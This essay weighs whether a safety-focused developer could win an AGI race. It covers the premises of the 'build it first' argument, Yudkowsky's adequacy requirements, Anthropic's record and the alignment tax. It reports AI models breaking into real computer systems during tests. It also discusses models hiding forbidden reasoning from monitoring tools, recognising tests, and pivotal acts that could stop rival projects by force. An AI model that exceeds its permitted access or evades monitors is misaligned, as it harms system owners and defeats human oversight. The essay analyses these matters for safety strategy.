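# Whether a safety-focused developer could win a race to AGI, and how wider belief in short timelines changes its chances

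## The argument for building AGI first, and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its next product as well as its staff would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still call AGI hypothetical, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a few researchers think it already exists.

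Some of the people who most fear AGI are trying to build it because they think somebody will build it anyway, and that a careful developer would do it better than a careless one.

Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers intend. If a manager orders a call centre to cut waiting times and the staff respond by hanging up on callers, the manager has an alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues use the sorcerer's apprentice as their example, and they explain why AI developers have the same problem. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to collect the reward without doing the job. Developers can also see what a system does but mostly can't see why, so a system with the wrong goal may behave well in training and differently in use.

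Timelines are beliefs about how long it will be until AGI, and short timelines mean a few years. How soon people expect AGI affects what they do now. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade.

A race is a contest in which each developer gains from arriving before the others and can arrive sooner by taking less care. Two newspapers chasing the same scandal are in a race, since both want to print first and can print sooner by checking fewer facts. The lead is the time the second developer needs to reach what the first can do now. If one paper has its story at noon and the other will have it at five, the lead is five hours. The paper in front can check everything and still print first if checking takes two hours, but if checking takes eight, it has to either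 skip some checks or risk printing second.

### The argument in six premises

The argument predates most of the companies that now make it. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and by OpenAI.

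Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the case more fully. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the company is building a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. They also grant that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

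Tan (2025) calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A developer that thinks its rivals' safety work is worse than its own sees a benefit in building AGI first besides profit, because doing so keeps a rival from causing a disaster.

Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon in any case, whether or not the careful developer takes part.
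2. The first developer to build it can keep later systems from doing harm.
3. The careful project stays more careful than its rivals when it is under pressure.
4. Its lead is longer than the time safety costs.
5. Its taking part does not speed up or enlarge the race enough to cancel the gain.
6. The alternatives are worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies a similar set of four assumptions behind the view that a state, usually the United States, should race: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it alone brings decisive power, a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. These assumptions support racing out of national self-interest. The paper points out that a moral case for racing must also assume that the actor's winning would be much better for the world. A careful developer's argument is a moral one,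 so it needs this assumption too. The premises about the developer's care and its lead have to support it, because winning would improve nothing if the developer then behaved like everyone else.

People often mistake a weaker argument for this one. Askell and Carlsmith speak of being at the frontier, which is not the same as being first. Tan takes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to hold a position that in effect requires outpacing less careful rivals. Amodei (2026) rejects that reading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that his "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers push other companies to adopt them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This version depends on rivals copying those practices. It does not require that the first developer to build AGI control what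 comes after, or that its lead be longer than the time that safety work takes. But Amodei keeps the stronger argument for authoritarian states, which he writes must not be allowed to build AI first.

### Who is competing in December 2026

Several companies, most of them American, are near the front in AI. In August, *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a survey by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which had by then merged with Musk's SpaceX, as the four American giants. Meta now belongs on the list too. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reports the ranking at Arena, a site where users vote blind on models' answers. In the week to 22 November, Google had the top three places, Meta the fourth and a new Anthropic model the seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, 39 points behind the leader. On this kind of scale, that means voters would pick the leader's answer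 about 56 times in 100. Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent also had models on Arena's boards. The gap between American and Chinese models is wider on standardised tests. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 60 for Google's best model, 59 for Anthropic's and 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Souissi adds that OpenAI's models do better on such tests than in users' votes. The leading companies also have plenty of money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison, put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Newer laboratories are further behind, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2024 and 2025.

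The number of companies able to build frontier models has risen quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Amodei estimated in a ChinaTalk interview that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier.

### What more rivals, and richer ones, do to the premises

All six premises depend in some way on the number of serious competitors and their funding. Both depend on how widely people believe in short timelines, since investors, governments and engineers commit more to AGI when they think it is near. Wider belief in short timelines can either raise or lower a safety-focused developer's chances of winning.

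The premise that someone will build AGI in any case is stronger now that more companies are trying. Altman's email named only Google, so his claim would have looked weaker if Google had lost interest. Now five American companies and several Chinese ones are at work. If any one of them withdrew, little would change, and its staff and investors could go elsewhere. Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible. But developers may be partly responsible for what looks inevitable. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

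The premise about the lead suffers most. A lead is the distance to the closest pursuer, so every well-funded newcomer is another chance that somebody is close behind. Suppose safety costs six months, and each rival has a 20 percent chance of being less than six months back. Against one rival, the leader has enough time with probability 80 percent. Against five, if their chances are independent, the figure is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. (The numbers are invented. Real rivals are not independent either: they read the same papers and hire from one another, so they may bunch together behind the leader or fall back together.)

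The leader must also choose to use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to use its lead that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies, and eventually governments, to gain that time by slowing down together, rather than by using Anthropic's lead.

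More rivals also put more pressure on a project to be less careful, and several formal race models try to capture this relationship. The argument depends on how the project behaves when a delay would make it lose first place, and good intentions at the founding are weak evidence about that. Tan adds a problem that grows with the number of developers. He describes Amodei, Musk and Altman as each justifying speed by believing he is more competent at safety than the others. If three developers each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, traces the pressure to commercial incentives. He sees a few unencumbered companies in an "outright race" for market share and investors' cash, which Anthropic is currently winning.

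The premise that the first developer can keep later systems from doing harm usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AGI is supposed to provide this lead. It automates most labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together speed up research and economic growth, and the resulting economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. They question whether arriving first would bring such power. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. Several of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, such as a gradual handover of power to AI systems, could also arrive long after the first AGI. In a crowded field there will be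 later systems, and a first system that behaves well does not by itself prevent them from doing harm. If the developer of a later system releases its weights, nobody can recall the copies.

When only a handful of enthusiasts believed in AGI, a new and visibly successful project could intensify the race by persuading investors and governments that the goal was within reach. Today they hardly need persuading and there are more rivals, so one more project adds proportionately less. But a leader can still speed up the race by showing rivals what is possible and forcing them to respond. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

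Amodei thinks that declining to build the technology would forgo its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He wants to hold the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on international cooperation and, perhaps, carefully designed deterrence as alternatives to racing. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to, partly because one's own conduct affects what the opponent does. A large field makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce. But governments are unlikely to negotiate over a technology they think is far off, so wider belief in short timelines could also make them more willing to negotiate.

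### Three questions that people run together

Writers easily move between three questions about a careful project: whether it can win, whether it should try, and whether its trying makes matters worse. The first is a forecast about money, chips, staff and leads. The second is a choice that depends on what else the project could do. The third depends on how everyone else reacts. The answers can differ; Karpf, for example, grants that Anthropic is ahead but objects to letting its chief executive set the pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner.

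A little arithmetic keeps the questions separate. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful project stays out and another developer builds AGI first. Let *c* be the chance if the careful project gets there first, and *p* the probability that it does. Finally, let *d* be the extra risk when it enters and loses, because its presence made the others hurry. Without the project the risk is *a*. With it, the risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)(*a* + *d*). Entering lowers the risk only if

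*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*d*.

If, for illustration, *a* is 20 percent, *c* is 10 percent and *d* is 5 percentage points, the project has to win more than one time in three to reduce the total risk. At a 30 percent chance of winning, its entry raises the total risk from 20 to 20.5 percent, even though its own system would be half as dangerous as anyone else's. At a 50 percent chance, the total falls to 17.5 percent. Even then, entering would be the worse choice if the same people could have brought the risk down to 15 percent by persuading developers to accept a common rule.

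The terms also change over time. For a founder deciding whether to start a company, *d* includes all the money and talent that the company's success would later draw into the field. A company that has been among the leaders for years has already drawn in much of that money and talent, and withdrawing would not undo this.

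## What a safety-focused project is, and what its victory would have to achieve

A safety-focused project is a developer that gives up speed or revenue for safety when they conflict. The definition depends on what a developer does because most companies that build AI say they care about safety, so their statements do little to tell them apart.

The definition leaves open how much a developer has to give up. A company could meet it by delaying a product for a week and losing some sales, and still cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* sets a far higher standard. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. He wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like, and MIRI published it in 2022.

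### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky used "trustworthy command" to mean that reliable people hold legal and practical control of the project's work, including any AGI it is running. Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries inside a trusted group, and operational security keeps spies and thieves from taking the code. A commitment to the common good covers both the welfare of people alive now and the very long-term future. Alignment mindset means that somebody with real authority can invent new ways of making AGI safe, and that everyone else on the project expects this to be extremely hard. The project also needs enough computing power, talent and private know-how to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

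He graded performance on each requirement as token, improving, adequate or excellent, though he added that he tended to see only adequate and inadequate.

| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control rejects the very idea of aligning AGI | The whole command, board included, understands the danger, and the board lets technical leaders keep the means to erase the AI if the board tries to give it away |
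| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed |
| Common good | Leaders do not talk openly about how good it would be to be dictator | Leaders hold back from doing everything that seems good to them, and put not harming humanity first |
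| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically do what its owner wants | A technical leader who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited authority to apply them |
| Resources | Enough money, staff and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead that rivals could not obviously close |

Yudkowsky thought that failing one requirement could make meeting the others useless, because he expected a dangerous interval of at least a year. During that time, the project's AGI would be powerful enough to destroy the world if somebody removed its restraints, but its makers could not yet trust it to stop other projects. Anyone who copied the code then could remove the restraints. If several governments got copies, each would fear the others, and he thought at least one would probably get the alignment question wrong. Leaked ideas alone could be enough,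 since he guessed that they would let another group build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

The lead therefore depends on secrecy and security, and secrecy depends on a board that won't decide to publish everything. A long lead doesn't help a project if nobody in it knows how to align an AGI. If the project succeeds, the people in command gain enormous power, so their commitment to the common good matters too. Yudkowsky also observed that when two projects merge, the combined project gets the lower of their two grades. For example, screened staff who share a building with unscreened staff are no longer secure. Even if a project had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 53 percent chance of meeting them all.

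His forecast may be wrong. If an AGI's power comes mostly from large data centres, a thief who has the code but not the chips is less dangerous than he supposed. The requirements also conflict. Yudkowsky thought military-grade security would probably do more harm than good, because he doubted that anyone able to provide it could be trusted in command. Enough money to lead the field usually comes from investors, who also want a say.

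Alignment mindset is the hardest requirement to use as a test. Yudkowsky argued that people with only ordinary caution can't recognise the deeper kind, so a company's leaders may not know that they lack it. He wrote that a new project would have to trust him, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano to supply it. A standard that only two or three people can apply is of little use to outsiders. Yudkowsky thought no project in 2017 was adequate or close to it. He put DeepMind, now part of Google, ahead of OpenAI in several respects, but thought neither had made any progress on alignment mindset.

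### Careful in what sense?

A developer that publishes a lot of safety research and releases new models as fast as anyone isn't safety-focused unless it gives something up to do the research. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell, so a purely commercial company would work on them too. The papers may still reduce risk if other developers use them, but that benefit doesn't depend on the publisher winning the race.

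A developer that is careful only while it is ahead is harder to classify. Suppose it has a year's lead and spends three months on extra tests. Then a rival closes to within a month, and the company cuts the tests to two weeks. It met the definition before the rival got close and failed it afterwards. Its record from when it was well ahead is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a close race. Its managers can reasonably argue that if they stop to test and a careless rival passes them, the world gets the rival's AGI anyway. A public promise to slow down whenever named rivals do the same would be better evidence of care than a good record, because outsiders could check whether the company kept it.

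Another developer might always put safety first but be three years behind. It would meet the definition of a safety-focused project but fail Yudkowsky's standard solely because it lacks resources. It could develop methods that others use, advise governments and give worried engineers somewhere to work, but it couldn't win. If its founders decided they had to catch up to matter, they would need investors and speed, and would face the same pressure as everyone else.

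### Anthropic as the live case

Dario Amodei believes that a careful company has to be at the front. He argued this in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies and had published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives both sides. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. He also objected to the company's changed safety commitments, a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

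Amodei answered that the chips, the computing deals and the use of AI in research were ordinary business and predated his call to pace the frontier. He defended the changed commitments as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the comment better. He argued that Anthropic had made sacrifices that far outweighed Calvin's list. It had supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.

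Both lists can be accurate. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal in Amodei's examples, though he thinks other considerations forced several of those decisions. The examples count under the definition, which covers revenue as well as speed. But refusing Chinese customers loses money without slowing research, and delaying Mythos held back a release, not necessarily research. The first items on Calvin's list are all about going faster. Together, the lists describe a company that gives up revenue more readily than speed, and speed matters most for whether a project stays careful in a race. The comment about second place also suggests that the company's care depends on being ahead, although a single remark that its chief executive regrets isn't enough to establish that.

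METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has looked at Anthropic more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It said that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from milder misalignment. It also admitted that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grew.

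METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic will find it harder to make its case that the risk is low for later models, because the case rests partly on the claim that current models have no strong hidden abilities, and a company trying to build AGI intends to make its models more capable.

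Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

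Yudkowsky would recognise this as research closure, and a developer that wants to protect its lead has good reason for it. But the public then has to rely on METR's word, and METR can work only with Anthropic's permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that METR could not be an effective check, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it works from a shared centre that houses some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. The October review counts against the suspicion that METR would be too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but the complaint about authority stands, since evaluators who find a problem can't make Anthropic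 fix it.

Security has also been a weak point. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident days later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Yudkowsky's requirement was mostly about preventing theft, but a project that had to hold a dangerous AGI for a year would also need to contain the model, and these incidents were failures of containment. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that an OpenAI model had also broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

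On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its conduct. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

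*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement's signatories rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run AI companies themselves. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's marketing is misleading without agreeing on what a safe company would do, so the statement is of little use as a standard. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing, and a reader could accept every charge and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

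Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. The argument for building AGI first holds only if the careful project is better than its rivals by enough to justify the race. A project that rates higher than all its rivals on Yudkowsky's scale may still be at the "token" level.

### The second developer

Even if a careful project builds AGI first and its system behaves well, the other developers are still working, and one of them may cause the disaster a year later.

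The previous section assumed a 20 percent risk if the careful project stayed out and another developer built AGI first. Suppose the careful project's own system carries a 2 percent risk. If the project arrives first but can do nothing about the next developer, whose system still carries a 20 percent risk, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20, or 21.6 percent. That is slightly worse than if the project had stayed out, because the world now faces both risks. If the project has an even chance of making the later system harmless, the total falls to 11.8 percent. These figures are invented, and a rival might learn caution from the leader's example. Still, a careful winner reduces the risk mostly by making other developers' systems less dangerous.

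In 2017, MIRI described how this might work, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period to work out what they wanted that future to be. To get one, they would first have to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, when somebody might cause a catastrophe by building AGI. Ending it would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to have an early AGI do the science and engineering.

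That AGI would not need to do everything. MIRI proposed a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed for a small set of concrete tasks. MIRI wanted developers to work extremely hard on alignment and also to keep the system's abilities few, because each extra ability has to be aligned and can go wrong. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger corrected readers who thought the phrase meant a *minimally* aligned AGI, built with as little safety work as possible. He added that the list described what success would probably look like in the world, and was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

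MIRI wanted an adequate project with a technological edge to build this system. Its developers would have to understand the system well enough to explain what each part was working on and how the parts fitted together. Today's developers mostly can't do this, so by MIRI's standard a developer could have a comfortable lead and still not be ready to use that lead.

People at MIRI used the term "pivotal act" for an action large enough to end the danger. In a later online discussion, a participant in MIRI's internal debates recalled suggesting that an AI might make billions of dollars, and being told that the act had to be much bigger. Another participant objected to treating the term as a synonym for taking over the world, and said that an international ban on AI would count.

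In Yudkowsky's version, the first AGI would give its operators great power even though it would be weak by later standards. Its makers would have limited its abilities to keep it understandable, so it could not defend anyone against a true superintelligence. They would therefore have to watch every other AGI project closely enough to stop a dangerous one. He concluded that a single authority would have a veto over all serious uses of AGI, and he made commitment to the common good a requirement because of what that authority might forbid.

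A leader has roughly four ways to get from a safe first system to a world in which later systems are safe too. One is to give its safety method away, which could work if the method takes little extra time or resources to use. Rivals don't want their own systems to act against them, so most would use it, and the world would end up with many safe systems under different owners. The leader would need only enough time to find the method and share it. If the method takes a lot of extra time or resources, though, developers in a hurry will skip it, and one such developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

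A leader whose safety methods continue to require a lot of resources could try to stay ahead permanently. Its systems would have to remain strong enough to contain anything that less careful rivals built, while it spent resources on safety that they did not. It would need this lead in manufacturing and defence as well as in software.

Governments could also use regulation to prevent other developers from building AGI unsafely. They might require every developer to use the safe method, which would remove the advantage of skipping it. Or they might allow only the leader to continue, which would give one company a monopoly on AGI. A company that campaigns for strict rules can expect people to suspect it of wanting that monopoly, as Anthropic has found. National laws don't bind foreign developers, so regulation would eventually require an agreement between governments.

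The remaining option is for the leader, or a government acting with it, to stop its rivals by force. This is attractive because it needs nobody's agreement, but dangerous for the same reason. Rivals who expected it would have a reason to hurry, hide their work or strike first. A project willing to use force would also look to everyone else much like the unaccountable power it set out to prevent.

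More competitors make all four harder. A shared method has to suit the least careful developer, a permanent lead has to hold against every rival, a law has to cover more countries, and force has to be used against more targets who can retaliate. Wider belief that AGI is near has a mixed effect. It makes governments more likely to regulate, but also more likely to take control of a leading project before it can act alone. In 2017 a small group could imagine ending the acute risk period before most governments had noticed it. That is much harder to imagine now that several companies and their governments are watching one another.

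### Whether a small group should attempt it

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai argues that people should have rejected this kind of plan from the start, even if alignment had turned out to be fairly easy. ("Friendly AI" is an older name for AI with goals that are good for people.) The essay is about MIRI as it was around 2013. People who knew the organisation dispute how far it ever meant to build such a system itself, but Wei Dai thinks many of his objections apply to the companies now in the race.

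One difficulty is that a small team would miss some problems. Some dangers are easy to demonstrate, such as a model that writes instructions for a weapon. Others are hard to notice or explain, and Wei Dai calls these illegible. A small team can't know that it has found them all, so it can't be justifiably confident enough to switch the system on. A cautious team would therefore never switch it on and would achieve nothing, while a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless.

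Another objection is philosophical. An AGI that shapes the future has to act on some view of what is good, and MIRI's view was new and contested. Yudkowsky wanted an adequate project to commit itself in the long run to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. It is risky to rely on an untested theory when the result affects everyone. MIRI's idea of a minimal AGI partly answers this objection, because it leaves the hardest moral questions for the stable period, but whoever holds the veto in the meantime still has to act on some moral view.

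Wei Dai also objects that the plan lacks legitimacy. If it worked, it would at some point give a small group the power to change or destroy the world. He argues that most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it, so the group would have had to break widely held ethical rules. He cites the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. He also thinks the plan encouraged competitors.

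Steven Byrnes replied in the comments, describing his answer as three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He accepts that hidden problems, untested philosophy, concentrated power and missing consent are all very bad, but he thinks any other builder would face them too. A large international AGI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would have better procedures. But it would still have to settle on some untested moral philosophy, and it would still overlook some hidden problems, put a few key people in a position to seize power, and expose the world to a risk that most of the world didn't want. If it waited for global agreement, somebody else would build AGI first. As Byrnes understood them, supporters of the small-group plan had always presented it as a very bad plan that was better than the alternatives. To refute it, a critic therefore has to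 name a better plan rather than list its faults.

Byrnes is right about the form of the argument, but his conclusion depends on how hard it is to stop everyone else. He believes superintelligence needs good ideas more than computing power. If so, small groups could eventually build it almost anywhere, and preventing them would be close to hopeless. But leading AI companies in 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, which governments can see. As long as AGI takes that much equipment, having nobody build it yet is more realistic than he allows.

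The same problems could also affect some builders more than others. A project that lets thousands of outside scientists examine its work should find more hidden faults than one that keeps secrets even from its own staff. But Yudkowsky's standard requires that kind of secrecy, and Anthropic's redactions show how a company can come to adopt it for understandable reasons. Secrecy helps a careful project keep its lead but makes its mistakes harder to find, so the project has to trade one against the other. As for consent, Byrnes grants that a more democratic project would be more ethical in its procedures and doubts only that it would lead to a better outcome. People who think that others have a right to refuse such a risk will give the procedures more weight.

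Wei Dai's alternative is to pause or slow AI and use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can tackle the problem. Byrnes doubts that raising human intelligence would help. He notes that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them might bring the same outcome sooner.

MIRI itself has changed its mind about which option is least bad. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its main policy goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it had expected. MIRI still thought the effort was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

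## How much time safety costs

Whether a careful developer's lead is long enough depends on how much extra time, computing power or performance the developer gives up to make its system safe. Researchers often call this the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release an unsafe system. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning a system makes it useless, and a careful developer has nothing to compete with.

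### Delays, slower research and weaker products

Safety work can cause a one-off delay, when a developer holds back a finished system while staff test and repair it. It can also permanently slow the developer's pace, because people and chips used for safety aren't making the next system more capable.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of a rival that does no safety work. The leader can either accept a four-month delay for safety at the end or put a fifth of its staff and chips into safety from now on. With the second option, it takes 25 percent longer to reach AGI if its research slows in proportion.

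| Time the leader would need at full speed | With a four-month delay | With a fifth of resources on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | Leader wins by 2 months | Leader wins by 3 months |
| 2 years | Leader wins by 2 months | Tie |
| 4 years | Leader wins by 2 months | Leader loses by 6 months |

The delay costs the same however far off AGI is, but the cost of the slower pace grows with the distance. A company that expects AGI next year can therefore afford a large permanent safety team more easily than one that expects it in 2035. (Losing a fifth of its resources would probably slow a company by less than a fifth, since extra staff and chips bring diminishing returns. The rival would then take longer to catch up, but the pattern would be the same.)

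If researchers can solve alignment once for all systems, safety work mostly delays developers. If every stronger system needs new alignment work, developers have to devote a share of their resources to it for as long as they keep building. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats both as special cases of a safety burden that varies with how capable the technology is.

Safety can also make a product weaker or more expensive to run. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring this "alignment tax" by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 percent. He thought even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can switch between models easily. His example was OpenAI's image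 generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. A developer that loses customers has less money for chips, so a weaker product eventually slows its research as well.

This matters much less for systems that a company uses only for its own safety research. Leike imagined automated alignment work that would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. A careful developer could therefore put its in-house AI researchers under slow, expensive safeguards that customers would not tolerate.

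### Reasons to expect a large cost

In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (July 2017), Nate Soares of MIRI listed 17 kinds of discovery that could force a leading team to stop and rebuild its system. He imagined a group called DeepAI that had hurried to build a system able to learn and reason across many subjects, using large neural networks and a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the group didn't care about the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year.

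Suppose the group does care, and wants an alarm that goes off when the system's reasoning involves something forbidden. That reasoning may be too convoluted for a simple program to classify. It may arise from many scattered parts, or the system's internal language may change faster than the monitoring tools can track. The group then has to rebuild the system to make monitoring possible.

The group might also try to stop the system from reasoning about certain subjects, such as how to deceive people. In one of Soares's examples, that ban leaves the system unable to ask its programmers clarifying questions. In another, a ban on thinking too hard about geopolitics stops the system from thinking at all, because a vital part of it had been using imaginary geopolitical problems to manage its own resources.

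Or the group's plan may require putting the system where hostile people can reach it, and the system may turn out to be easy to trick, blackmail or talk into revealing its secrets. Soares expected hardening it to take many months.

He meant these as alternatives, so a team could avoid 16 of the problems and still lose half a year to the other one. If each had only a 10 percent chance of happening, and the chances were independent, the team would have an 83 percent chance of meeting at least one. (The 10 percent is invented, and problems with a common cause would tend to come together.)

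When he published the list, Soares warned that it was narrow and that the real difficulty would come earlier. A team's crude tools might show that its system was planning to kill everyone, and the team might have no idea how to change that. If the team trained the system until the tools showed nothing alarming, it would mostly teach the system to do such thinking in ways the tools couldn't detect.

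Because he expected such delays, Soares, like Yudkowsky, thought a careful group needed a lead of more than a year.

Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) gives a more precise estimate. He compared a responsible project with a careless one that cuts every corner, assuming that both have the same ideas and similar computing power. The responsible project hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky thought it would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project needed one year, the responsible one would need at least six more months. The two-year figure applies only when the careless project needs more than four years.

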